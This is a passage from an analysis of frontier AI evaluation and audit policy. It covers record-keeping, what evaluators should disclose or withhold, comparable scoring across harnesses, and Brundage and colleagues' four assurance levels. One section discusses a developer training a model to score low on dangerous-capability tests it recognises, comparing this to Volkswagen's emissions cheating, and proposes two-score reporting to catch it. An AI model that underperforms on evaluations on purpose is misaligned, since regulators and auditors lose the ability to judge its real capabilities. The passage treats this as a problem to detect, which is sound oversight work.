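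A custody rule also has to specify what happens when a record is missing. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors, like financial auditors, to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Regulators could treat missing records similarly and resolve the doubt against whoever was responsible for keeping them. That would give both sides a reason to keep records even without fines.

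### What to publish and what to withhold

Evaluators could be required to keep records without having to publish them. ISED argues that evaluators should disclose as much as possible by default, because this lets others replicate the work, find its flaws and judge whether it applies to their own use of the model. It also wants evaluators to disclose any relationship with the developer, so that readers can judge whether they need further independent testing.

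ISED makes exceptions for three kinds of material: questions that contain dangerous information (such as how to make a weapon), methods for bypassing a model's safeguards, and test questions that developers could train on. For dangerous questions, the evaluator can still describe how it wrote and checked them and provide harmless invented examples. To limit contamination, ISED argues that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of the questions, because a developer could use the published ones to generate similar training material. The exact proportion is an open question.

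The exceptions prevent readers from finding mistakes in withheld questions, as happened with FrontierMath. ISED's separation of three audiences could reduce this problem. The public would receive enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes could receive more sensitive details, and the developer could receive the detailed findings it needs to fix the model. A second government institute could then check dangerous questions without anyone publishing them.

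This would work less well for universities and small nonprofits, which may be independent and competent but have no official status. ISED also lets the evaluator decide what to withhold, so an evaluator could withhold a weak test by claiming it is dangerous. A compulsory rule could let evaluators withhold dangerous material only if they gave it to at least one qualified outside reviewer, who would publicly confirm that the questions and answers were sound. The reviewer would not need access to the model, so the review would take much less work than a replication.

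### Comparable scores and tests that developers can prepare for

Shared protocols would make scores easier to compare. Batzner and colleagues cite reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The difference came from the harness. A shared definition can matter just as much. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better, and the formula is

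perplexity = e^(total prediction error / N).

Some programs calculate perplexity per token and others per word. For Llama-2-7B on the same text, the result is 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, although the model's predictions are identical. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who compared 5.47 in one paper with 8.79 in another would wrongly conclude that the models differ.

A shared protocol can spread one mistake to every team, as happened with the faulty test machines in the government network's cyber exercise. Developers may also prepare for a test they know, and ISED warns that overly rigid standards could encourage this.

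In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that software in some Volkswagen cars recognised the official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time and the air pressure. Outside the test, the software made the pollution controls work less well. Bucknall and colleagues cite this case and think Volkswagen might not have managed it without such detailed knowledge of the test. An AI developer would not need software to recognise a test, because it usually knows when one is happening and controls the model throughout.

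Secrecy about methods also has drawbacks. ARC (now METR) tested one of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic said afterwards that it could have helped find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about ARC's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could instead give evaluators more information about the model. Evaluators might waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would remain more independent.

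Evaluators could share the scoring and the report format while each team chose its own elicitation. The NAAIMES guidance comes close to this, since it fixes the graders but not the prompts. Brundage and colleagues would give evaluators more freedom. They favour standard steps for planning, gathering evidence and reporting, but want auditors to choose their own metrics and success criteria. Auditors would then not have to accept a developer's preferred measure, but the results of two audits might not be comparable.

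Each team could report two scores, one with a common harness and one with the best methods it can find. If both teams score 40% with the common harness, but one reaches 60% and the other 45% with their own methods, the difference is probably due to elicitation. If the common-harness scores are 40% and 25%, the teams should first look for a fault or for a difference in the model they received.

This arrangement also makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for the test. A developer benefits from a low score on a dangerous capability and could train a model to do badly with a harness it knows, but this would be much harder with methods the developer had never seen. An unusually large gap between the two scores would deserve investigation, although good elicitation could also produce one. The shared grader remains a weak point, but people could reduce the risk by checking a random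 sample of transcripts, without running the model again.

### Four levels of assurance

Lawmakers can require some of these measures without requiring all of them. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a developer can justify. They also give their own rough estimates of the costs.

| Level | Length | How auditors test | What records they see | Estimated cost |
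|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Their own tests, by remote access to several versions of the model | Mostly the company's own statements and documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Also re-run a sample of the company's tests and check that the audited model is the deployed one | Also samples of training and testing logs, and records of decisions | $1 million or more |
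| AAL-3, high | Several years | Also monitor models continuously, with several auditing organisations | Also detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also use several independently chosen teams that share no dependencies | Also tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure | Several million dollars a year |

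At AAL-1, an auditor can find obvious dangers but takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor can also find carelessness or selective reporting of good results, but still assumes the company is not actively deceiving the auditors. At AAL-3, auditors should detect most concealment, and an AAL-4 audit should withstand a determined effort to cheat. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They regard AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible.

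This scheme makes re-running tests part of the audit at AAL-2 and adds verification by fully separate teams only at AAL-4. That order is reasonable for replication, since each step needs more staff and deeper access, but it suits custody records less well. The scheme ranks records by how well they would expose fraud, and tamper-evident logs across a whole company are difficult to implement. But most of the disputes over test scores in earlier sections arose from different set-ups or honest mistakes, and simple records would have helped explain many of them. An evaluator could keep a dated list of versions, settings, discarded runs and hashes even in a three-week audit. Brundage and colleagues do want every audit documented well enough for another auditor to reproduce the approach, which would cover much of that list.

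The levels also suggest another answer to who decides when a test needs repeating, because Brundage and colleagues attach the requirement to the company instead of the result. For example, the "most advanced" group could include any company that had, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. A developer could not avoid re-runs by calling a particular test unimportant, though it could dispute how far behind its competitors it was.

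Many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would probably gain influence or work from such a scheme, though they did not necessarily endorse every claim in the paper. Brundage and colleagues do not settle which level the law should require, but they want governments to make audits a condition of public contracts, with stricter conditions in areas such as health and defence. This could bring in audits without a general law, but developers that don't sell to governments could ignore it, and a company could still release a model to the public before any audit began.
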